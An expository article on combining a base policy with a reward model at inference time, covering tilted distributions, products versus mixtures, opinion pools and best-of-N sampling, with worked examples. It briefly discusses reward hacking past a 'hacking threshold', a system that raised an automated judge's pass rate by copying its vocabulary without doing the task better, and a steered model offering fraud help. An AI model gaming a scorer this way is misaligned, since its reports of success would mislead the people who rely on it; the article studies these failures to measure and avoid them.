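# Combining a policy with a reward model at inference time, and the trade-off between task performance and preference satisfaction

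## The base policy, the reward model and what is traded between them

Inference-time steering changes how a trained AI system behaves while it is in use, without changing its weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets). It usually uses two models. The base policy can already do something useful, such as answer questions, play a game or guide a robot. The reward model scores each of the base policy's proposals by how well it is expected to satisfy some preference, such as a preference for harmless answers or for routes that keep off the grass. A rule combines the two models every time the system makes a choice. Work on the subject, some of which uses the terms "test time" or "decoding time", covers language models, game-playing agents and robots. A common concern in this work is that a system that follows the reward model more closely may get worse at what the base policy could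 do before.

### A policy as a set of probabilities

A policy gives a probability to each option open to a system in a given situation. For a language model the options are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the situation is the user's prompt plus whatever text the model has produced so far. After "The capital of the United States is", a model might put 90% on "Washington" and spread the rest over the tens of thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. It draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give in this form:

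p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The base policy defines a distribution over next tokens and also over whole responses, and a reward model can act at either level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes methods that draw several complete responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N) from methods that adjust the next-token probabilities at every step. Most practical methods are approximations, because there are too many possible responses to list and reweight directly. A response of only 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10⁹⁴ possibilities.

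Games are easier because the list of options is short. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) steer agents that play the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of 134 text adventures in which every scene offers a choice of actions. Their base agent estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. A softmax function then turns the estimates into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so estimates of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

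A robot chooses from a continuous range of actions. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) steer policies that start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a sequence of movements. Such a policy is still a probability distribution, but engineers know it mainly through the samples they draw from it.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

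Most people would struggle to write down a formula for a good answer, yet they can usually say which of two answers they like better. Developers therefore show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and record the choices. To turn choices into scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, which links the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ to the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

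Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it so that the responses people chose score higher than those they rejected. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

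This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

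The formula also makes assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. Real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose that 73% of annotators always prefer a brief answer and 27% always prefer a long one. The fitted reward gap between the two answers is 1, the same as if every annotator weakly preferred the brief answer and chose the long one 27% of the time. Because disagreement between annotators and uncertainty within each annotator can produce the same gap, the reward model doesn't distinguish them, which matters a great deal when it is used to serve individual users.

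Many of the "reward models" in this field have a different origin. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, uses the term broadly enough to include fixed rules and software tools. Mujtaba and colleagues train classifiers on labelled game scenes to detect killing, deception and other violations. Jia and How write cost functions by hand. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) describes a preference score learned by comparing a human's correction with the robot's own action from the same starting state. In each case, something outside the base policy supplies a score.

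### Why steer a fixed model at all

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the base policy further to maximize the reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. This requires access to the weights and enough computing power to change them, and a customer who uses a model through a company's interface may have neither. Even with full access, fine-tuning can be too expensive. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a laboratory can often tune a guide model of 1 or 7 billion parameters when tuning a base model of 70 billion is impractical.

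Steering also requires some access to the policy, and how much depends on the method. Best-of-N needs only finished responses and a way to score them. Token-level methods need next-token probabilities, and Jia and How's robot method has to read and edit the planned movement between sampling steps. In practice, lacking access to the weights therefore rules out some of these methods too.

Another reason to adapt a policy at inference time is that people's preferences differ. *PrefPI* (2026) points out that a robot may know how to complete a task, while one user wants it to move faster and another wants a different path or final position. Retraining the policy for each user would defeat the purpose of a general policy. Preferences also change over time, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) lists the ability to follow changing objectives among the main advantages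 of inference-time methods, which it presents as an alternative or a complement to reinforcement learning.

The strength of the steering can still be adjusted after training. *PARM* (2025) shows this with a request for help with insurance fraud. The steered model started to describe ways to commit the fraud when all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. At equal weights, its reply still opened with an offer of steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, so weighting two goals equally need not produce what a person would recognise as a compromise.

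However, steering adds computation every time the model is used, while fine-tuning requires a lot of computation only once. *PITA* (2025) describes steering techniques as computationally intensive.

### Reward error and conflicting goals

When steering makes a system worse at something, there are two quite different explanations, and the literature often runs them together.

One source of the trade-off is reward error, where people want a single thing and the reward model measures it imperfectly. The score that the system optimises is the proxy reward, and the true quality it stands for is the gold reward. In a clean example, Wang and colleagues pair a model that answers multiple-choice science questions from images and text with an artificial proxy that marks wrong answers as correct at a rate they choose. The gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the proxy made no mistakes,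 following it completely would give perfect accuracy and there would be no trade-off. Every loss in this set-up comes from error in the policy or the proxy.

Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Each score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so the highest-scoring response is still the best one by the gold reward. Errors do harm when they favour particular behaviour, such as length or a stock phrase, because selection by score then brings more of that behaviour.

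The other explanation is that the reward model represents something people want in addition to the task, and the two goals conflict. Jia and How's delivery robot should stay off residential lawns, but not if the detour leads over a kerb that it cannot climb. Even a perfect lawn detector would not remove this conflict, because the detour and the kerb would stay the same. Jia and How add that a route across the grass need not be a failure of the base policy, since the policy had no information about the lawn.

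One way to tell the explanations apart is to replace the reward model with perfect labels and see whether the loss disappears. Mujtaba and colleagues include an "oracle" agent that picks actions by the benchmark's true ethical labels. It averages 13.1 game points, against 29.67 for the unsteered base agent and 11.98 for an agent that acts at random. Classifier mistakes cannot explain that loss, because the oracle makes none. But the gap overstates the loss caused by the conflict itself, because the oracle minimises violations without regard to points and so will pass over harmless actions that would have scored. An agent with perfect labels that also optimised for points would be a fairer comparison.

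Under pure reward error, one steering strength gives the most gold reward, and a better reward model makes it possible to steer more strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point past which optimising the proxy further lowers the true reward. Under conflicting goals, no single setting is best for everyone. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one, and the achievable policies that no other achievable policy dominates form the Pareto front. The oracle dominates the random agent, with slightly more points and fewer violations (82 on a scale where the random agent scores 100). It does not dominate the base agent, which has far more points but also more violations (162 on the same scale). Choosing between the oracle and the base agent requires a judgement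 about how to weigh points against violations, which better classifiers cannot provide.

Conflict in this sense occurs mostly near the Pareto front. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that several rewards can rise together farther from the front. Jia and How report that steering improved both navigation success and compliance with the surface preference. This result supports the method, but it is weak evidence that the goals are compatible, because the base policy may just have had room to improve on both.

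Most real cases mix the two explanations. The classifiers in the MACHIAVELLI experiments are right about 89% of the time on average, so a steered agent loses points partly to their mistakes and partly to the conflict. The term "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability after alignment, covers both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of this tax measure different things, and concludes that researchers should measure safety, preference fit and task usefulness together rather than assume a loss is unavoidable. That recommendation seems right.

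### The measures and their blind spots

The task score measures what the base policy's developers wanted it to achieve, such as points, correct answers or completed deliveries. It does not measure how the system achieved them. Compared with the random agent, the MACHIAVELLI base agent earns more than twice as many points and commits about 62% more violations.

Researchers could settle most questions if they could observe the gold reward, which they can when a task has an answer key. For helpfulness or good taste, the "true reward is an idealization", as Wahi puts it, and researchers substitute independent tests, expert review or another model. A substitute that shares the proxy's faults will hide them. For example, if both favour long answers, padding an answer will look like an improvement.

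A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers the steered system's response to a rival system's. It can reveal a failure that the proxy score misses. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), stronger steering raised the average reward of one token-level method while its win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. However, a win rate depends on the choice of rival, does not measure the size of each win, and reflects the judge's preferences. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an automated judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that task did not change.

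KL divergence measures how far the combined policy π has moved from the base policy p. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y)/p(y):

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / p(y) )

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and it is zero for identical policies. If the base policy gives each of two possible answers a 50% chance, changing those chances to 90% and 10% produces a divergence of 0.37 nats. The measure's main weakness is that this figure is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. If the base policy produces some exploit of the reward model 10% of the time, a policy that produces it every time is only 2.3 nats away. Wahi makes the same point in general terms, noting that a policy can move far in directions where the scorer stays accurate, or move a little and exploit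 a flaw in the scorer.

Diversity metrics measure how much a system's responses to the same prompt differ, for instance by counting distinct phrases or comparing the responses' meanings. They do not measure quality. Random text is very diverse, and diversity may fall because the system has stopped giving bad answers or because it has stopped giving good but unusual ones.

Computation may be the hardest quantity to compare, although it is the easiest to report. A count of sampled responses leaves out the length of each response and the size of the scoring model. The total number of arithmetic operations leaves out delay, which is small when a system draws its samples in parallel and large when it must run a reward model before every token. Neither figure shows whether steering takes less computation overall than fine-tuning, since that depends on how many times people will use the model before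 their preferences change.

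## Two ways to combine them: tempered products and weighted mixtures

A combination rule turns the base policy's probabilities and the reward model's scores into one new set of probabilities. Most methods either multiply the two models' values for each option, which gives a tempered product, or average them, which gives a weighted mixture. The choice matters most when the models rate an option differently. The product also follows from a short argument about what steering should optimise.

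### From a KL penalty to the tilted distribution

If a developer asks only for the highest expected reward, the best policy always returns the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They point out that even a perfect reward model would produce it, because the objective gives no credit for preserving anything else about the base policy. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy p:

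J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ p)

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from the policy π, and λ is the price of one nat of divergence. To find the best π, write both terms as a single sum and take out a factor of −λ:

J(π) = −λ · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (p(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)) )

The quantity p(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z fixes that:

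π*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. π* is the tilted distribution with reward weight β = 1/λ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, and Wang and colleagues trace the result to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Many papers, including Korbak and colleagues', write the penalty λ as β, so a large β in those papers means weak steering.

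The proof also shows why the tilted distribution π* has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. A policy with the same divergence and more expected reward would have a higher J, but π* maximizes J.

Comparing two responses removes Z and makes the rule easier to read:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = p(y₁) / p(y₂) · e^(β(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

With β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. Suppose the base policy is four times as likely to give one answer as another, but the less likely answer scores 2 points higher. The reward multiplies that answer's odds by 7.4, so the tilted policy gives it 65% of the time. Only the difference in scores enters the formula, so the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model has no effect. Doubling every score is the same as doubling β, so a value of β that works for one reward model may be far too strong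 for another.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior, e^(βr) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. A yes-or-no preference fits the same pattern. For example, to stop a dialogue system from cursing, a developer can set the probability of every response that contains a curse to zero and rescale the others proportionally.

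This interpretation separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A steered system can then fail because the target was wrong or because the sampler did not get close to it, and the two failures need different remedies. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives limited guidance on settings such as the strength of steering.

### Adding an exponent to the base policy

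The tilted distribution takes the base policy's probabilities at face value. But a model's most likely answer is often better than a random draw from its distribution, so a developer may want to sharpen the base policy as well as tilt it. Wang and colleagues do this by adding a multiple of the base policy's own log-probability to the reward, and maximise

E_π[β · r(y) + (α − 1) · log p(y)] − KL(π ‖ p)

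The derivation above applies unchanged to this larger reward. Its solution is proportional to p(y) · e^(β·r(y) + (α−1)·log p(y)), which simplifies to the tempered product:

π(y) ∝ p(y)^α · e^(β·r(y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with a normalising constant to make the probabilities sum to 1. An exponent α above 1 sharpens the base policy and an exponent between 0 and 1 flattens it. With α = 2 and no reward, for example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%. The exponents behave as follows at their landmark values:

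| Setting | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | The base policy |
| α = 1, β = 1 | The tilted distribution at the reward model's own scale |
| α = 0 | The reward alone decides |
| α = 0, β = 0 | Every option is equally likely |
| α → ∞, β fixed | The base policy's most likely response |
| β → ∞, α fixed and positive | The highest-scoring response that the base policy could produce |
| α below 0 | Responses that the base policy finds unlikely gain probability |
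| β below 0 | Responses with low scores gain probability |

Wang and colleagues allow a negative β for a proxy so misleading that its reverse is closer to the gold reward. When both exponents are positive, the ratio of α to β determines which response is most likely, and their overall size determines how strongly the policy concentrates on that response.

When α differs from 1, the tempered product gives the most reward for its divergence from a sharpened or flattened version of the base policy, rather than from the original. Using the sharpened version is reasonable if random samples from the base policy contain mistakes that its most likely answers do not.

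### The weighted mixture

Averaging requires a second policy, because a score of 4.2 and a probability of 30% are not on the same scale. Wang and colleagues turn the scores into such a policy with a softmax function:

q(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(z)

The tempered product is then proportional to p(y)^α · q(y)^β, and the weighted mixture is

π(y) = (1 − w) · p(y) + w · q(y)

with a mixture weight w between 0 and 1. Drawing from a mixture amounts to tossing a biased coin, then letting q choose with probability w and p choose otherwise. The two models never have to consider the same option together.

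This construction of q works for a short list of actions but fails for text. There are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens. If 10³⁰ of them are readable and each scores 20 points more than gibberish, the higher score multiplies each readable response's weight by about 500 million, but together they still have less than one part in 10⁵⁵ of the total. A policy built from the scores alone would therefore produce only gibberish. A mixture for language models needs a q that already produces readable text, such as a copy of the base policy fine-tuned on the preference. The product avoids this problem because the base policy gives gibberish almost no probability, and multiplying by a reward factor of any ordinary size keeps that probability low.

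### An example with three actions

For example, a delivery robot might have three options. Crossing a lawn earns a task score of 1 but violates the preference for staying off the grass. Taking a path earns 0.8 and satisfies the preference. Staying put earns 0 and also satisfies it. The base policy gives crossing the lawn a high probability, while the preference policy splits its probability almost evenly between taking the path and staying put.

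| Policy | Cross the lawn | Take the path | Stay put | Task score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy p | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Preference policy q | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Equal mixture (w = ½) | 30.5% | 42% | 27.5% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Product, both exponents ½ | 11.9% | 63.7% | 24.3% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Product, both exponents 1 | 3.0% | 84.7% | 12.3% | 0.71 | 0.97 |

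With both exponents at 1, the product multiplies each pair of probabilities, which gives 0.006 for the lawn, 0.1715 for the path and 0.025 for staying put. Dividing by their sum, 0.2025, gives the path a probability of 84.7%. Each model alone chooses the path less than half the time. The product favors it because the preference policy gives the lawn very little probability and the base policy gives staying put very little, so only the path has substantial probability under both.

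No value of w lets the mixture match the product on both scores. The mixture's scores always lie on the straight line between those of p and q, so a mixture with the product's preference score of 0.97 would have a task score of only 0.42.

Part of the product's advantage, though, comes from sharpening rather than multiplication. Exponents of ½ give each model half the weight, which makes the comparison with the equal mixture fairer. At that setting, the product scores much higher on preference (0.88 against 0.70) and slightly lower on the task (0.63 against 0.64). Raising both exponents to 1 concentrates the policy on the path, which improves both scores.

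The example also depends on a good compromise being available. If roadworks close the path and both policies rescale their remaining probabilities, the product with exponents of 1 stays put 81% of the time and its task score drops to 0.19. The equal mixture still crosses the lawn 47% of the time. When no option has a reasonably high probability under both models, the product favors the choice of whichever model has the more lopsided probabilities.

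### The two directions of KL divergence

Both rules are optimal, but for different definitions of staying close to the two models. KL divergence is not symmetric, so "close to p" can mean a small KL(π ‖ p) or a small KL(p ‖ π). Give the base policy a weight of 1 − w and the preference policy a weight of w, so that the weights sum to one. Measured from π to the models, the total weighted divergence is

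(1 − w) · KL(π ‖ p) + w · KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ π_product) − log Z

where π_product is the product with exponents 1 − w and w, and Z is now the sum of p^(1−w) · q^w over all options. Since Z does not depend on π, the product minimises this total. In the other direction,

(1 − w) · KL(p ‖ π) + w · KL(q ‖ π) = KL(π_mixture ‖ π) + a constant

so the mixture minimises this one. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, set out both results for equal weights, and *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) tabulates them for any number of weighted sources.

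KL(π ‖ p) is infinite if π ever does something to which p gives no probability, so the product, which keeps this divergence small for both models, must avoid whatever either model rules out. KL(p ‖ π) is infinite if π never does something that p sometimes does, so the mixture, which keeps this divergence small, must include everything that either model might do. Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, therefore describes the product as a logical AND and the mixture as a logical OR. The models act as constraints that all hold at once in the product, and as rival hypotheses, only one of which is true, in the mixture.

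When the exponents do not sum to one, the KL result determines only their ratio. Minimising KL(π ‖ p) + KL(π ‖ q) gives exponents of ½ and ½. Raising both exponents to 1 sharpens the distribution, and that choice needs its own justification.

### Opinion pools and products of experts

Statisticians studied both rules as ways to merge several experts' probability judgements long before anyone used them to steer a language model. Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the proposals in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Statisticians call the weighted mixture a linear opinion pool and the product a logarithmic opinion pool, because the product averages log-probabilities. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, credit the linear pool to a 1961 proposal by Stone and mention an attribution to Laplace.

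Each pool has a consistency property that the other lacks. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 20%, and then a radar reading arrives that is four times as likely if rain is coming. With equal weights, a logarithmic pool gives 80% whether the forecasters update before or after pooling, while a linear pool gives 80% if they pool first and 72% if they update first. Allard and colleagues call this indifference to order "external Bayesianity", and report Genest and Zidek's result that it requires a logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one. This property matters for steering because a content filter or an extra reward multiplies probabilities just as new evidence does. With a mixture, the result depends on whether the developer applies the filter to each model or to the combination.

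The linear pool does not depend on how finely the options are divided. If the robot's designer merges the path and staying put into a single option called "keep off the grass", the equal mixture still crosses the lawn 30.5% of the time. The product with exponents of 1 crosses it 3.0% of the time before the merger and 1.5% after it. This sensitivity is an easily overlooked weakness of products, since a designer may have no principled way to decide what counts as one action.

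*Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) brought the product into machine learning. It argues that mixtures work badly for complicated data because mixing always makes a distribution vaguer, while a product can be much sharper than any of its parts. In a model of sentences, one expert could favor sentences whose tenses agree, and another could favor sentences whose subject and verb agree in number. Each would give high probability to many bad sentences, but a sentence would need to meet both conditions to receive a high probability from the product. Hinton trained the experts together, which encouraged them to differ on everything that does not occur in the data. A base policy and a reward model are not normally trained to complement each other in this way, so a steered system is closer to the older opinion pool. When a low score from one model vetoes an output, the score may reflect real information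 or may just be an error.

Exponents of 1 for both models are appropriate when the sources provide independent evidence about the same question, as Allard and colleagues explain. If an event starts at even odds and two independent witnesses would each raise its probability to 70%, together they raise it to 84%. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 70%. In simulations of geological problems, where different measurements offer partial information about the same rock, Allard and colleagues found that logarithmic pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst. A base policy and its reward model may be less independent than a core sample and a seismic survey, because when both are language models, they may share training data and therefore mistakes.

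### When one model is confidently wrong

When the policies are combined as a product, a faulty preference model can nearly rule out the right action by giving it a very low probability. Suppose there are two actions, and the base policy chooses the right one 90% of the time. A faulty preference model gives the right action 0.1% and the wrong one 99.9%. The product with exponents of 1 gives the right action a probability of 0.9%, while the equal mixture gives it 45%.

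The base policy gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the right action and the preference model gives odds of 999 to 1 against it, so their product gives odds of 111 to 1 against it. The model with the more extreme probabilities has more influence on the product, even if it is less reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 999 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of only 6.9 points, which a badly scaled reward model can easily produce.

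Lowering β weakens the veto. At β = 0.5 the right action recovers to 22%, and at β = 0.3 it reaches 53%. But this also weakens the preference model when it is right, so Wang and colleagues use examples with known answers to set the exponents. Allard and colleagues suggest another precaution, which is to keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. This prevents the product from being undefined when one source gives an option 0% and another gives it 100%. It doesn't help in the example above, where the faulty model is already inside those limits.

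Some protection remains if the exponents sum to one. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that an equal-weight product or mixture gives every option a log-probability at least as high as the average of the models' log-probabilities. In the example, this guarantees the right action a probability of at least 3%. The product with exponents of ½ gives it 8.7%, while the product with exponents of 1 gives it 0.9%, which is below the guarantee. Sharpening therefore helps when both models give a good option substantial probability, and hurts when one of them puts nearly all its probability on a wrong option.

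A mixture is safer when the preference model makes confident mistakes, but a product is safer when the model gives actions similar scores because it lacks the information to rank them. If the preference model gives all three of the robot's actions the same score, the product with exponents of 1 leaves the base policy unchanged. The equal mixture samples from this uninformative model half of the time, which raises the chance of staying put from 5% to 19%.

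### The mixture's floor

The mixture's resistance to a bad preference model follows from a one-line proof. Let t(y) be the task reward for option y, and assume that it is never negative. The expected task reward of the mixture is

E_π[t] = (1 − w) · E_p[t] + w · E_q[t] ≥ (1 − w) · E_p[t]

because E_q[t], as an average of non-negative numbers, cannot be negative. With w = 0.1, the steered system keeps at least 90% of the base policy's expected task reward, however bad the preference model is. The product has no such floor. If the right action in the two-action example earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the product keeps only 1% of the base policy's task reward.

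The assumption about negative rewards matters. If the worst option has a task reward of −100, a preference model that always chooses it adds −10 to the mixture's average reward at w = 0.1, which could cancel the base policy's entire contribution. The floor also applies to only one choice at a time. Over many steps, an early action from the preference policy can lead to a situation that the base policy handles badly.

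By the same equation, the mixture's expected score on any measure is a weighted average of the two models' scores, so it can never beat the better of them. The product can score higher than both. For example, suppose the robot earns a point only for taking the path, which satisfies both the task and the preference. The base policy then averages 0.35, the preference policy 0.49, the equal mixture 0.42, and the product with exponents of 1 averages 0.85.

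A mixture can also choose actions that the base policy never would. If p gives an action no probability and q gives it 20%, an equal mixture takes it 10% of the time. This could be useful when the base policy has overlooked a good option, and dangerous when it has learned to avoid an action, such as driving off a kerb, for reasons that the preference model does not represent. For any positive α, a product cannot select an action that the base policy gives zero probability, even if that action is the best one available. If the preference policy forbids an action, an equal mixture still takes it half as often as the base policy does, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "never curse".

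### Why exact sampling becomes intractable

For the robot, exact sampling from the product takes three multiplications, a sum and three divisions. The sum is the normalising constant, which requires a probability and a score for every option. There are far too many possible text responses, even short ones, to compute these for each.

It may seem that a language model could avoid the problem by choosing one token at a time, since there are only tens of thousands of tokens. But a reward model scores finished responses, so the correct probability of the next token depends on everything that could follow it. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains, the denominator for a single token sums over every possible continuation of the text so far. Under the tilted distribution, the chance of a token a after the text so far is

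π*(a | text so far) ∝ p(a | text so far) · E_p[e^(β·r(y)) | text so far, a]

where the expectation averages over all the ways in which the base policy might finish the response. Suppose that two opening words are equally likely. Responses that begin with the first word score 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, while all responses that begin with the second word score 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, yet with β = 1 the tilted policy chooses the first word 61% of the time, because exponentiation gives high scores extra weight. A sampler that knew only the average reward after each word would get this wrong.

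The base exponent creates a similar difficulty even without a reward. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with word B 40% of the time, followed by a single certain ending. Applying α = 2 to each next-token probability raises the chance of A to 69%. Applying it to complete responses, as the formula for the tempered product requires, lowers the chance of A to 18%, because each response that starts with A has a probability of only 6%. A language model's temperature setting sharpens or flattens one token's distribution at a time, so changing it is not the same as changing α for whole responses. Wang and colleagues could compute the product exactly in their science-question experiment because each answer was a single letter.

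It is sometimes possible to sample exactly from the product without computing the normalising constant. Hinton describes a procedure in which every expert draws an option independently, and all of them draw again until they agree. The robot's two policies would agree about once in five attempts, and the agreed options would follow the product with exponents of 1. But two language models writing long responses would almost never agree word for word.

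A more practical version, rejection sampling, draws a response from the base policy and accepts it with probability e^(β(r(y) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible score. Accepted responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. A yes-or-no filter can require few draws. For example, if the base policy curses in 10% of its responses and the filter rejects those, the system needs 1.1 draws on average. With β = 1 and a reward model that scores nearly every response 10 points below the maximum, the system needs about 22,000 draws.

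Sampling whole responses from a mixture doesn't require computing a normalising constant. The system tosses the coin once and uses the chosen model to generate the entire response. Each user therefore receives an ordinary response from either the base policy or the preference policy, and no single response has to satisfy both.

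## Choosing among complete responses

Rejection sampling can take thousands of draws because it continues until it accepts one. Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance. For each prompt, the system

1. draws N independent responses from the base policy,
2. scores each one with the reward model, and
3. returns the response with the highest score.

The user always receives a response that the base policy could have written unaided.

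The policy that results has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a base response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning y is therefore

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose the base policy gives a poor answer 30% of the time, an adequate one 60% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time. With four draws, these chances become 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4%.

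Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so the result is the same whether the excellent answer scores 1 point or 100 points more than the adequate one. A badly scaled reward model therefore does no harm here, although it can ruin a tilted distribution. However, best-of-N also ignores any useful information in the size of the gap.

### The return on extra samples

If there are no ties, the highest-scoring of N responses outscores a fresh response from the base policy with probability N/(N+1). All N + 1 responses come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the fresh one does so 1 time in N + 1.

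The KL divergence takes a little more work. Replace each score by its percentile u among the base policy's responses, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniform percentile, while the largest of N percentiles has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-N. Since log u averages −1/N, this gives

KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

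| N | Chance of outscoring a fresh response | KL formula (nats) | Gain in that chance from one more draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 16.7 points |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 0.33 points |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 0.02 points |

Moving from 16 draws to 64 quadruples the compute and adds about 4 percentage points to the win probability. If scores follow a normal distribution, the selected response's average score rises only from 1.77 to about 2.34 standard deviations above the base policy's mean. These figures describe the proxy reward, and the gold reward may fall while they rise.

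Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which researchers long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. In their example, the base policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, one better than the other. Even if best-of-N always returned the better answer, its KL divergence from the base policy would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. The win probability against a fresh response from the base policy cannot exceed 75%, because the fresh response is the same good answer half of the time and a tie counts as half a win.

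The formula fails in this example because the same answer appears repeatedly among the draws. It is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is plausible for long, free-form text. It fails once the top-scoring response is likely to appear several times among the N draws. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even at about 20 draws. Published comparisons that rely on it therefore overstate how far best-of-N strays from the base policy. According to Beirami and colleagues, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

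### How close best-of-N comes to the tilted distribution

Since the tilted distribution earns the most expected reward for its divergence, it provides a standard for judging best-of-N. The two can differ a lot when there are few options. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three answers, which have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 moves 0.42 nats from the base policy, and a tilted distribution can be tuned to move equally far:

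| Policy | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.24 |
| Tilted distribution | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0.32 |

Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from making the middle answer more likely, though that answer is hardly any better than the worst. The tilted distribution depends on the size of the reward gaps, so it moves probability to the best answer. In this example, best-of-N stays clearly below the optimal trade-off until N reaches about 50.

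The loss is much smaller when scores vary smoothly. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77, and a tilted distribution that moves 1.84 nats raises it by 1.92. Best-of-16 therefore achieves about 92% of the possible gain.

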